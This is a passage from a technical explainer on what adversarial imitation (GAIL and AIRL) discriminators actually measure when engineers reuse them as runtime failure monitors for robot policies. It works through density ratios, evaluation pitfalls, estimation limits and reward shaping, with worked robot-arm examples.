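# What adversarial imitation discriminators measure when they are used as behavior monitors

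## How the discriminator is trained and what a behavior monitor needs

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods that train an agent to copy an expert from recordings alone. These methods train two models together, a policy and a discriminator. The policy, usually a neural network, chooses the agent's action in each situation. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the expert's recorded behavior from the policy's, and its output serves as the policy's reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL. The discriminator is not needed once training ends, but some engineers keep it to score the running policy and raise an alarm when the score is low. Whether that is sensible depends on what the score measures, which depends on how the discriminator was trained.

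### A robot arm and its demonstrations

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a wooden block and place it on a tray. At each moment, the arm and its surroundings are in some state (joint angles, gripper opening, block position), and the arm takes an action, which is a small motor command. The policy π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. One attempt at the task is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The demonstrations are trajectories that a skilled operator recorded while steering the arm by hand.

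In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward for each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the total. Imitation learning is for tasks where nobody has specified a reward. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, uses supervised learning to fit the policy to the operator's actions. Small errors then carry the arm into states that the recordings never covered, where its actions get worse and the errors compound.

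GAIL compares whole patterns of behavior instead. Its central quantity is the occupancy measure, written ρ (rho), which states how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Here P(sₜ = s | π) is the chance that the arm is in state s at step t, and γ (gamma), a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the operator nearly always approaches the block from the left, the expert's ρ is large for those movements and close to zero for an approach from above. Policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one to one, so a learner that matched the expert's ρ exactly would have copied the expert's policy. But ρ contains only the frequencies of visits, not whether they helped with the task.

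### The training loop

Nobody can compute ρ for a real arm, so engineers train the discriminator to tell the operator's samples from the policy's. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the training loop in the form that most current code follows.

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and store its state-action pairs. Early on, the arm swings past the block or closes its gripper on air.
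2. Give the expert's pairs the label 1 and the policy's pairs the label 0, shuffle them, and train the discriminator on small batches. Its output D lies between 0 and 1. The loss is cross-entropy: −ln D(s, a) for an expert pair and −ln(1 − D(s, a)) for a policy pair. An expert pair with D = 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with D = 0.1 costs 2.30, so training pushes D towards the probability that a pair came from the expert.
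3. Hold the discriminator fixed and turn its output into a reward, r(s, a) = −ln(1 − D(s, a)). A movement with D = 0.3 earns 0.36 and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30.
4. Update the policy on that reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Santana illustrates one turn of the loop with made-up scores. A trajectory from the policy first scores 0.3. After the policy update, the arm produces a trajectory that scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the new behavior, and the score falls to 0.5 even though the arm's movement has not changed.

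The labels in step 2 record whether the operator or the policy produced a movement, not how it turned out. Late in training, the policy may place the block perfectly, but its pairs still get the label 0. If the operator fumbled in one of the demonstrations, the pairs from that fumble get the label 1.

The loop trains policies well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder locomotion tasks it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. But a long series of slightly different discriminators guided the policies to that performance, so the result does not show that the last discriminator is reliable.

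Label conventions for the discriminator differ, and assuming the wrong one can reverse the meaning of a monitor's scores. In Ho and Ermon's paper, a high D means that the policy produced the behavior. Most later code reverses this, including the open-source imitation library, whose documentation lists a function called "logits_expert_is_high". (The logit is log D − log(1 − D), the network's raw output before it is converted to a probability, and is zero when D is 0.5.) From here on, high D means expert-like.

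Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) describe AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method keeps the same loop but builds a reward function into the discriminator, so that engineers can later extract that function and use it elsewhere. Fu et al. consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward because, at its theoretical optimum, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action.

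### Why people reuse the discriminator

The discriminator is attractive as a behavior monitor because it is already trained and takes as input exactly what the arm produces at each step. It is also small. Ho and Ermon's had two hidden layers of 100 units, and a network that size runs in a fraction of the time between two motor commands.

The bigger attraction of using a GAIL discriminator as a monitor is that nobody has to collect and label failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the many ways a single trained policy failed at putting a square on a peg, a very simple manipulation task. It dropped the square too early or too late, set it down tilted in several ways, or failed to pick it up. The paper also describes an earlier project that needed about 2,000 trajectories, roughly two hours of robot time, to gather enough failures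 to train a classifier. A classifier trained on one set of failures may still miss other kinds. A GAIL discriminator seems to avoid both problems because it has already trained on thousands of the policy's own poor attempts.

*Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) puts a threshold on a GAIL-style discriminator to predict failures. *ReMAV* (2023) runs AIRL on an autonomous vehicle's recorded driving and uses the learned reward to look for likely failure events. It treats the recorded driving as positive examples without assuming that it is expert. A high score could therefore mean at most that the car is driving as it usually does, which may not be well.

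### What a monitor has to do

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that takes everything observed so far in an episode and returns a number at each step. The alarm goes off the first time that number crosses a threshold, and that step is the detection time. The paper's number rises with trouble, whereas a discriminator's output D falls, so a monitor that uses D raises the alarm when D drops below the threshold.

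An alarm can save the block if it comes as the arm's grip begins to slip, but not if it comes as the block hits the floor. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) therefore asks for a warning at the earliest possible step, based only on the history up to that step.

Evaluations often break that condition. In the robot benchmark that *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) examines, a successful episode stops as soon as the task is done, after a median of 13 planning steps, while a failed one runs to the limit, with a median of 28. Episode length alone separates the two groups perfectly. Comparing the groups by each episode's most alarming score therefore makes almost any score look good, because a longer episode has more chances to produce an extreme value. Comparing episodes at the same elapsed time is fairer, but it is still biased because the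 successful episodes that are still running at later steps are the slow ones.

Two rates summarize the errors. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate) is the share of failed episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable episodes in which it raises one. Suppose the arm fails in 50 test episodes and succeeds in 200. With the threshold at D = 0.3, the alarm might go off in 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes, giving a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. With the threshold at 0.5, it might go off in 47 failures and 50 successes, raising the rates to 94% and 25%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the pair of rates for every threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis.

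The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen success. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* defines it the same way for medical tests. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the score separates the groups well but rates successes as more alarming than failures, as happens when someone mixes up the two GAIL labeling conventions.

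A good AUC is necessary but not enough, because AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds and the operator has to pick one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replays the recorded actions of software agents through a simple monitor. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The strict threshold might be suitable for resetting an agent automatically, and the looser one for alerting a human.

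The AUC over whole episodes also doesn't measure when the alarms come. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared two versions of a failure classifier on 600 simulated robot episodes, half of them failures. The versions had similar AUCs over whole episodes, 0.930 and 0.923. But halfway through the episode, at a false alarm rate of 5%, the version with the higher AUC had detected 8% of the failures, while the version with the lower AUC had detected 37%.

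Finally, the score must keep its meaning when something changes, such as the tray, the lighting or a retrained policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained monitors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, over all 20 possible splits. A score from Xu and colleagues, which estimates how common an observation is among successful runs, had an AUC of 0.904 when its training covered all six tasks and 0.634 on unseen ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own monitor, which tracks the robot's progress on its task, went from 0.909 to 0.900. This kind of robustness is therefore possible, but a good result on familiar tasks doesn't show that a monitor has it. A discriminator is also sensitive to a change of policy, because half of its training data came from the old policy and D still describes a contrast with that policy after it is replaced.

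### Three readings of the score

A low D while the arm is working could be read in three ways. Under the quality reading, D is high when behavior serves the goal of the task. Santana calls it "a natural idea" to treat D as a measure of how good the behavior is, and GAIL uses it that way in training. Under the typicality reading, D is high when behavior is common among the demonstrations, whether or not it helps. Under the artifact reading, D depends on how and when the discriminator was trained, for instance on which policy supplied the negative samples (the behavior labeled 0) and when the weights were saved.

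Four things the arm might do show the differences. The operator in this example has a habit of releasing the block slightly too high, which sometimes chips it.

| Behavior | Example | D if it tracks quality | D if it tracks typicality | D if it is a training artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual and good | Grasps from the left, sets the block down gently | High | High | High against an early, clumsy policy; near 0.5 against a late one that does the same |
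| Unusual and good | Finds the block against a wall, grasps it from above, sets it down gently | High | Low | Low if the training policy often did this; otherwise anything |
| Usual and bad | Grasps from the left, lets go too high, chips the block | Low | High | High or near 0.5, depending on the snapshot |
| Unusual and bad | Sweeps the block off the table | Low | Low | Low if the training policy often did this; otherwise anything |

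A real score can mix all three. An ordinary test set may fail to distinguish quality from typicality because the two scores differ only in the table's two middle rows. If the demonstrations are excellent and most failures look strange, few test cases fall in those rows, and a pure typicality score will look like a quality score. It may even make a decent alarm. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tests a monitor that records the normal ranges of generic statistics and goes off when a program leaves them. The monitor "responds to change, whether or not the program fails", and it missed only 3% of 295 failures in the video game Seaquest and 12% of 34 in another game, Kangaroo.

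A detector trained only on normal runs can also flag behavior that is unusual but good. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) gives examples of harmless events that such a detector can flag, such as a fly landing on the table or a person walking past in the background. The paper's method passes every anomaly to a second model, which works with images and text and decides whether the anomaly threatens the task, as a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron does.

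Bad behavior that looks normal is harder to catch. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had a real robot arm pour coffee beans into a bowl, their monitor had an AUC of only 0.26. They suspect that beans can spill by chance while the arm's actions stay within the normal range, and that a few stray beans barely change the camera image. This explanation is plausible, but the same kind of monitor had an AUC of 0.84 on pouring when trained only on other tasks, which casts some doubt on it.

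An engineer can test for a training artifact by recording one episode of the arm and scoring it with two snapshots of the discriminator, saved at different points in training. Because the recorded behavior is fixed, any difference between the scores comes from the training.

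## Working out what a GAIL score means

Two snapshots of a discriminator can give the same recorded episode different scores because each has learned to distinguish the demonstrations from a different policy's behavior. For an ideal discriminator, a short derivation gives an exact formula for how that policy affects the score.

### The score of an ideal discriminator

Suppose the discriminator has unlimited data and can score each state-action pair independently of every other. Take one pair, such as a particular grasp from the left. Let ρ_E be its share of the operator's pairs and ρ_π its share of the policy's pairs. (These are the occupancy measures from before, rescaled so that each adds up to 1.) If training draws equally from both sets, the grasp contributes this much to the cross-entropy loss:

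−ρ_E ln D − ρ_π ln(1 − D)

Raising D shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The loss is lowest where its slope, −ρ_E / D + ρ_π / (1 − D), equals zero, which gives the ideal score D*:

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

If the grasp makes up 12 in every 1,000 of the operator's pairs and 3 in every 1,000 of the policy's, D* is 12/(12 + 3), or 0.8. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved this formula in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) for the image-generating models from which GAIL takes its name and training loop. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding lemma for imitation.

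Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives the density ratio ρ_E / ρ_π, and the logit is the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 0.8 therefore means the grasp is four times as common in the operator's behavior as in the policy's (logit 1.39), while a score of 0.5 means it is equally common in both (logit 0).

The formula for D* does not include task success, so D* does not measure quality, although the two may well be correlated. It also does not measure how typical a movement is. A movement that makes up 40% of the demonstrations and 10% of the policy's behavior scores 0.8, and so does one that makes up 0.04% and 0.01%.

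Because the score doesn't measure typicality, it can rank rare behavior above common behavior. Suppose the operator lifts the block 10 cm on average and the policy lifts it 5 cm, and both heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The ideal logit is then 1.25 × (height in cm − 7.5). The operator's usual 10 cm lift scores 0.96. A 14 cm lift is about a seventh as common in the demonstrations, yet it scores 0.9997. A 30 cm lift, which the operator would practically never make, scores even higher, because the policy tends to lift lower than the operator and the score therefore keeps rising with height.

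D* would rank behavior by typicality if the negative samples covered all possible behavior evenly, because ρ_π would then be constant. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, point out that an ordinary probability density is itself a density ratio, usually with an even spread as the denominator. A GAIL policy's behavior is far from evenly spread, even at the start of training, when random motor commands mostly jiggle the arm near its starting position.

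A low score doesn't necessarily mean the action was wrong, either. The frequency of a state-action pair is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action in that state, so the logit is the sum of a state part and an action part. If the arm drifts somewhere the operator rarely went and then does exactly what the operator would have done there, the state part can still lower the score. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of methods for comparing random processes, warn against the same confusion in classifiers that take a history together with the next step. This matters in practice when an engineer adds up the logits over an episode. The sum of the action parts alone would compare how likely the two policies were to produce that episode, but the sum of GAIL's logits doesn't, because it also includes a state part from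 every step.

### One harmful habit and two policies

Suppose an expert does only three things. Behavior A is common and safe, B is less common but also safe, and C is harmful. The table shows how often each occurs in the demonstrations and under two policies, one from early in training and one from late, along with the resulting ideal scores.

| Behavior | Expert | Early policy | D* against early policy | Late policy | D* against late policy |
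|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.095 | 0.49 |
| C (harmful) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.67 |

The discriminator trained against the early policy is an excellent monitor. An alarm at D = 0.1 catches every C and nothing else, so the AUC is 1. The discriminator trained against the late policy gives C the highest score of the three, and the AUC is 0. C and the expert are the same in both cases, but the late policy does C half as often as the expert, which makes the expert-to-policy ratio for C equal to 2.

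The late score helps correct how often the policy does each behavior, which is useful in training but not in monitoring. GAIL is meant to reproduce the expert's frequencies, and the high reward for C pushes the policy to do C more often until it reaches the expert's 1%. If all three frequencies then match, every behavior scores 0.5, including the harmful one.

The reversal happens only if the demonstrations contain some C. If the expert never does C and the policy sometimes does, D* is 0 for C however rare it is, which is the best case for a monitor. Carefully chosen demonstrations may come close to this. The differences between the late policy and the expert are also tiny. Given equal numbers of samples from each, the ideal discriminator would label 50.25% correctly, compared with 70% for the early policy.

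An engineer can change what the score means by choosing different negatives, since they determine the ratio. *DiVeR* (2026), a method for choosing among a robot's candidate actions, uses successful trajectories as positives and failed ones as negatives. The same derivation then gives a logit equal to the log ratio of success visits to failure visits. This is much closer to quality, but the engineer must once again collect and label failures. *DiVeR* also weights some states more heavily in training, so it uses its final score to rank candidates rather than as an exact ratio.

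### The same result for language models

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the formula for language models. In the paper, a small "student" model learns to answer like a stronger "teacher", GPT-5 Chat, which supplies text but not the probabilities behind it. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's response to a prompt above the student's, and its score serves as the student's reward. The loss for each comparison is ln(1 + e^(student's score − teacher's score)), so it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

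Write τ(y | x) for the probability that the teacher gives response y to prompt x, and q(y | x) for the probability of y among the negative samples. The theorem gives the best possible score as

r*(x, y) = ln[τ(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, each with some probability under both teacher and negatives.

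In the proof, for any two responses, response 1 is drawn as the teacher's and response 2 as the negative with probability τ₁q₂, and the reverse happens with probability τ₂q₁. The combined loss from these two cases is lowest when response 1's score minus response 2's is ln(τ₁q₂ / τ₂q₁), which is the difference between their log ratios. Scoring each response by its log ratio satisfies this condition for all pairs at once.

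The constant c(x) matters for using such a score as a monitor. The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect one alarm threshold to work across prompts. GAIL's cross-entropy loss has no such free constant, so its ideal scores are comparable across states.

Ma and colleagues illustrate how the negatives affect the score with an example of two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student 20%. If all the negatives come from the current student, the ideal score for A exceeds that for B by ln 16, or 2.77. If half of them come instead from a pool of earlier students' responses, in which A and B are equally common, A's share of the negatives rises to 35% and the gap shrinks to 2.01, even though the teacher and the responses are the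 same.

The paper mixes in old responses to steady the training, which improves the student modestly. The same idea has a larger effect on the three behaviors above. If half of the negatives come from the early policy and half from the late one, the ideal scores for A, B and C are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.09, so the harmful behavior again scores lowest.

### Estimating the ratio from limited data

In practice, a discriminator's output depends on how many samples of each class it trains on. Suppose it trains on 1,000 of the operator's pairs and 9,000 of the policy's. A movement that is equally common in both then scores 0.1 instead of 0.5, and an alarm set at 0.3 would go off constantly. The usual correction is to multiply the odds, D / (1 − D), by the ratio of policy samples to expert samples, which is 9 here. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density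 Estimation* (2026) calls for this correction whenever the classes are unbalanced. *E-valuator* (2025), a monitor for AI agents, applies it to the odds from a simple logistic regression fitted at each step of a run. With a few hundred calibration examples, it kept the false alarm rate under control and detected more than the alternatives. So density ratios can make good alarms when the two classes are the ones the monitor has to separate.

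Correcting the odds afterwards is not always enough. Awaya and colleagues study boosted decision trees, which start from a probability of 0.5 and stop training before they have fully minimized the loss. With 1,000 samples in one group and 9,000 in the other, the correction turns that starting value into a ratio of 9, even though the classifier has not found any difference between the groups. A lightly trained neural network could well have the same bias. The simplest way to avoid it is to give the two groups equal total weight during training, for instance by drawing the same number of samples from each for every batch.

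Even with balanced classes, chance affects the scores of rare behaviors most. In samples of 1,000 from the expert and 1,000 from the late policy, harmful behavior C should appear about 10 times in the expert's sample and 5 times in the policy's. But there is roughly a 12% chance that it appears at least as often in the policy's sample as in the expert's. Counts of 7 for the expert and 8 for the policy would give C a score of 0.47, while counts of 13 and 3 would give it 0.81. Harmful behavior tends to be rare in both sets, so its score is likely to be among the noisiest.

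A flexible discriminator can also memorize its samples. The arm's joint angles vary continuously, so no two recorded pairs are identical, and a large enough network could give every operator pair a score of 1 and every policy pair a score of 0 even if the operator and the policy behaved identically. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training the discriminator to completion on finite data leads to overfitting, which is one reason they alternate short updates of the two models. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes the theoretically optimal discriminator from the "empirical discriminator" trained on a finite data set. An engineer can check for memorization by holding some demonstrations out of training. If the training demonstrations average 0.95 and the held-out ones 0.6, much of the score reflects whether a pair was in the training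 set.

A discriminator can also have the opposite fault of being too limited. One that only takes a weighted sum of some features will output 0.5 everywhere once the features' averages match. If the operator always releases the block at 2 cm, and the policy releases it at 0 cm half the time and at 4 cm the other half, the average height is the same and such a discriminator can't tell the two apart. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a discriminator that also includes squares and products of its features, which would catch this case. The paper still treats the density ratio as an idealized reading of its score, partly because the discriminator's form is still restricted. A score of 0.5 can mean that the policy matches the expert, or only that the discriminator can't represent how they differ.

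### When the two data sets barely overlap

The ratio is hardest to estimate when the expert and policy differ so much that the discriminator can easily tell them apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem, in which a classifier separates two very different sets of samples almost perfectly but still gets the ratio badly wrong. They measure the difference between the sets by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio over samples from the first set. In their experiments, estimates became unreliable above about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). At 20 nats, a typical expert sample is about 500 million times as likely under the expert as under the policy.

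The loss on an expert sample barely changes once the estimated ratio is large. If the discriminator estimates a ratio of 10,000, its loss on that sample is 0.0001, and raising the estimate to the correct 500 million would reduce the loss by less than 0.0001. A few unlucky samples can therefore change the estimate greatly.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann show this with two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier with a single adjustable parameter. The classifier could represent the true ratio exactly, and they could search for the best parameter directly, yet 10,000 samples still gave an estimate far from the truth. Over the range they tested, each further reduction in error of the same size required multiplying the number of samples.

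A robot's policy can easily diverge from its operator by 20 nats. If an arm has seven joints and the policy's command to each differs from the operator's by 2.4 standard deviations, the divergence is about 20 nats, assuming the commands follow independent bell curves of equal width. Scoring whole episodes makes 20 nats even easier to reach because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the log ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log ratios of its steps. A difference of only 0.1 nats per step adds up to 20 nats over 200 steps.

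In the extreme case where the two distributions don't overlap, the ideal discriminator outputs 1 on everything the expert does and 0 on everything the policy does. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) analyzes this case. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tests for it in a relative of GAIL that trains simulated characters to move, and reports that the method is prone to perfect discrimination. Such a discriminator correctly identifies who produced each movement, but it scores the policy's good and bad attempts close to 0, and a monitor has to tell them apart. If a gentle placement gets 0.0001 and a dropped block gets 0.0003, the difference probably means nothing.

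Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate data sets between the two, estimating the ratio between each pair of neighbors, and multiplying the results. In the bell-curve test, this gave a better estimate with 100 samples than the single classifier did with 100,000. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) replaces the chain of two-class classifiers with one classifier that has several classes. In newer work, Chen and colleagues note that every link in a chain adds its own error, and *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) states that its method may struggle when the distributions don't overlap. The standard GAIL loop uses none of these remedies. Its estimation problem gets easier as the policy approaches the expert, but the ratios then approach 1, and sampling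 noise can swamp their remaining differences from 1.

An engineer can check for a chasm before trusting the scores by plotting the estimated log ratios for samples from each side as two histograms, as the genomics paper suggests. If the histograms don't overlap, the two distributions barely overlap either. A second check is to average D / (1 − D) over fresh samples from the policy. The average should be close to 1, because multiplying each behavior's ratio by ρ_π gives ρ_E, which sums to 1. For the early policy in the table, the average is 0.50 × 1.8 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 1. An average far from 1 suggests that the scores are inaccurate as ratios, even if they separate the two groups well.

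### Behavior in neither data set

If neither the operator nor the policy ever produces some behavior, ρ_E and ρ_π are both zero for it. Its score then doesn't affect the loss, and the formula for D* gives 0/0. In their proof, Goodfellow and colleagues say that the discriminator "does not need to be defined" there. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) assumes that both densities are nonzero everywhere, because points that training never visits would otherwise have "undefined behavior".

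A wrong score does little lasting harm during training. If the policy moves into new states because the score is high there, the discriminator trains on those visits as negative samples in the next round, and the score falls. After deployment, the discriminator's weights are frozen, so wrong scores are no longer corrected.

The uncovered region is usually very large. One of Ho and Ermon's tests used four demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, or roughly 200 points in a continuous space. The policy's own samples add many more points, but only where that policy went. People want a monitor to catch events such as a hand reaching into the workspace, a jammed wrist joint or a glass in place of the block, and these may lie outside both sets.

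The network still outputs a number in such cases. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* calls the discriminator "arbitrarily defined" in this region, and Chen and colleagues describe such values as extrapolation rather than estimation. They also caution against treating missing overlap as thin overlap. More samples from the same two policies can improve an estimate where overlap is thin, but they can't supply a ratio for something neither policy does.

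Training several discriminators from different random starting weights can expose some of these cases. If one gives a frame 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the data did not determine the score. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* uses this kind of stability as one of its checks on learned ratios. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data did determine the score, because similar networks can extrapolate in the same way. For example, every linear discriminator fitted to the lifts of 5 and 10 cm would give a block thrown at the ceiling a score near 1. A separate anomaly detector addresses the problem more directly by checking whether the input resembles the recorded data.

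## Choosing which part of an AIRL discriminator to read

A GAIL discriminator produces a single score, but an AIRL discriminator has several parts, any of which an engineer could use as a monitor. These parts can rate the same movement in opposite ways. One of them, the reward term, equals the expert's true reward under strict conditions, so AIRL looks more promising than GAIL for monitoring.

### Five possible scores

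Fu and colleagues give the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Discriminator training adjusts only f, a neural network that outputs one number. The value of π(a | s) comes directly from the current policy. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f(s, a)) / π(a | s), so the discriminator's logit is f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

In the version of AIRL meant for recovering rewards, f has two parts of its own:

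f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, g is the reward term and h is the shaping term. A monitor could therefore read D, the logit, f, g or h.

At the theoretical optimum, where the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, so the logit is 0. This means f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), the log probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

| Output | Value at the optimum | What it tells a monitor |
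|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 everywhere | Nothing |
| Logit | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| f | log π_E(a \| s) | How often the expert takes this action in this state |
| g | True reward plus a constant, under the conditions below | How good this state is in itself |
| h | Expert's expected future total plus a constant, under the same conditions | How promising this state is |

Suppose the operator grasps the block from the left 60% of the time in a certain state, and f has reached ln 0.6, or −0.51. If the policy does this 30% of the time, D is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. If the policy does it 60% of the time, D is 0.5, and at 90% it is 0.4. f is the same in all three cases. A monitor that uses D needs a policy's action probabilities as an input, and replacing that policy changes the scores even when f is frozen.

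Before training converges, f also depends on the policy. Putting the ideal D* from the previous section into AIRL's formula gives f = log π_E(a | s) + log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)). The second term compares how often the expert and the policy visit the state, and it is zero only when they visit it equally often.

The word "reward" can also be misleading here. Fu and colleagues' algorithm uses the logit as the reward for training the policy, but the reward they carry over to new environments is g. An engineer who finds a saved function called "AIRL reward" should check which of the two it computes.

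### When f measures quality

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why f can be read as a measure of how good an action is. They model the expert as maximizing total reward plus a bonus for choosing actions at random. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total, bonus included, from taking action a and then continuing optimally. The value of the state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions, and the optimal policy is

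π_E(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

At the optimum, f is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s), known as the soft advantage. If a grasp from the left has a Q of 5 and a grasp from above has a Q of 3, the expert chooses the left 88% of the time. The two values of f are −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, just as the Q values do.

With a real operator, we infer values from frequencies instead. If the operator releases the block too high 90% of the time, f is −0.11 for the high release and −2.30 for a gentle one. Under the model, the high release must therefore be worth 2.2 more, even though it chips the block. The randomness bonus allows for occasional bad actions as mistakes, but the model can't distinguish a bad habit from a preference.

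f measures an action's quality only if the expert is close to optimal and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that human demonstrations rarely fit such models of expert behavior perfectly. Without those assumptions, f measures how typical an action is for the expert in that state.

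An ideal f still improves on GAIL's logit in one respect, because it has no state part and so doesn't penalize the right action in an unusual state. But f can't be used to tell whether the arm should be in that state at all, because the action probabilities sum to 1 in every state. When the block is already slipping and only one response makes sense, that response still gets an f near 0, the highest possible value. When ten approaches are equally good, each gets −2.30, so an alarm that triggers below −2 would go off whichever one the arm chose.

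Continuous motor commands add another problem, because π is then a probability density and f depends on the units of the commands. Expressing the commands for seven joints in radians instead of degrees raises f by about 28 without changing the movement. The logit stays the same because log π rises by the same amount.

### Shaping and the safe detour

In a deterministic environment whose true reward r depends only on the state, the ideal f equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward in the current state plus the change in the arm's prospects. The last two terms are an example of potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state.

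Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The potentials cancel over a whole trajectory, except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. For the same reason, demonstrations don't determine which potential, if any, a learned reward contains.

This does no harm in training, where the policy maximizes long-run totals, but a monitor may have to judge a single step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the arm makes a safe detour around a cup. The true reward is zero throughout, and the arm moves from a state with potential 10 to one with potential 6 and back.

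- Moving out scores 0.9 × 6 − 10 = −4.6.
- Moving back scores 0.9 × 10 − 6 = +3.

Suppose the arm hits the cup on the way back, which has a true reward of −2. That step also goes from potential 6 to potential 10, so it scores −2 + 3 = +1. An alarm that goes off on negative scores would stop the safe detour and let the collision pass.

These numbers illustrate shaping in general. A fully trained f over a finite set of actions is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be positive. But a partly trained f, or a reward term that takes the action as an input, can contain other potentials. Even the ideal f gives a harmful step a good score if later gains make up for the harm under the expert's reward.

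Summing scores over a window of steps helps somewhat. With each later step discounted by a further factor of γ, the detour scores −4.6 + 0.9 × 3 = −1.9. Skalse and colleagues give the general rule that over n steps, shaping contributes γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), which here is 0.81 × 10 − 10 = −1.9. An arm that stayed at potential 10 would score −1 on each step, which also sums to −1.9 after discounting. The two-step window therefore gives the detour and standing still the same score, but a window that ends halfway through the detour still gives −4.6.

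This cancellation doesn't happen in a plain moving average. Without discounting, the detour totals −1.6 and standing still totals −2, so the detour gets a higher average for no good reason.

Lengthening the window reduces the influence of the last state, but slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.9, the last state's potential has a weight of 0.005 after 50 steps. With γ at 0.99, the weight is still 0.61 after 50 steps and takes about 460 steps to fall to 0.01. The first state's potential keeps its full weight at any window length, so windows that start in different states remain hard to compare. Discounting also gives less weight to real harm late in the window. With γ at 0.9, a reward of −2 twenty steps in counts as −0.24.

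Shaping also makes a reward depend on the environment where it was learned. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, where command a leads from the start to a good state and command b leads to a bad one. A shaped reward can give +1 for command a and −1 for command b, and the agent still behaves optimally. If the effects of the two commands are then swapped, the shaped reward still gives +1 for command a, even though it now leads to the bad state.

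### When g equals the true reward

AIRL's answer to shaping is to let h absorb it, so that g contains only the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case, where g(s) = r(s) + k₁ and h(s) = V(s) + k₂ for some constants k₁ and k₂. Gleave and Toyer restate the theorem and spell out its assumptions:

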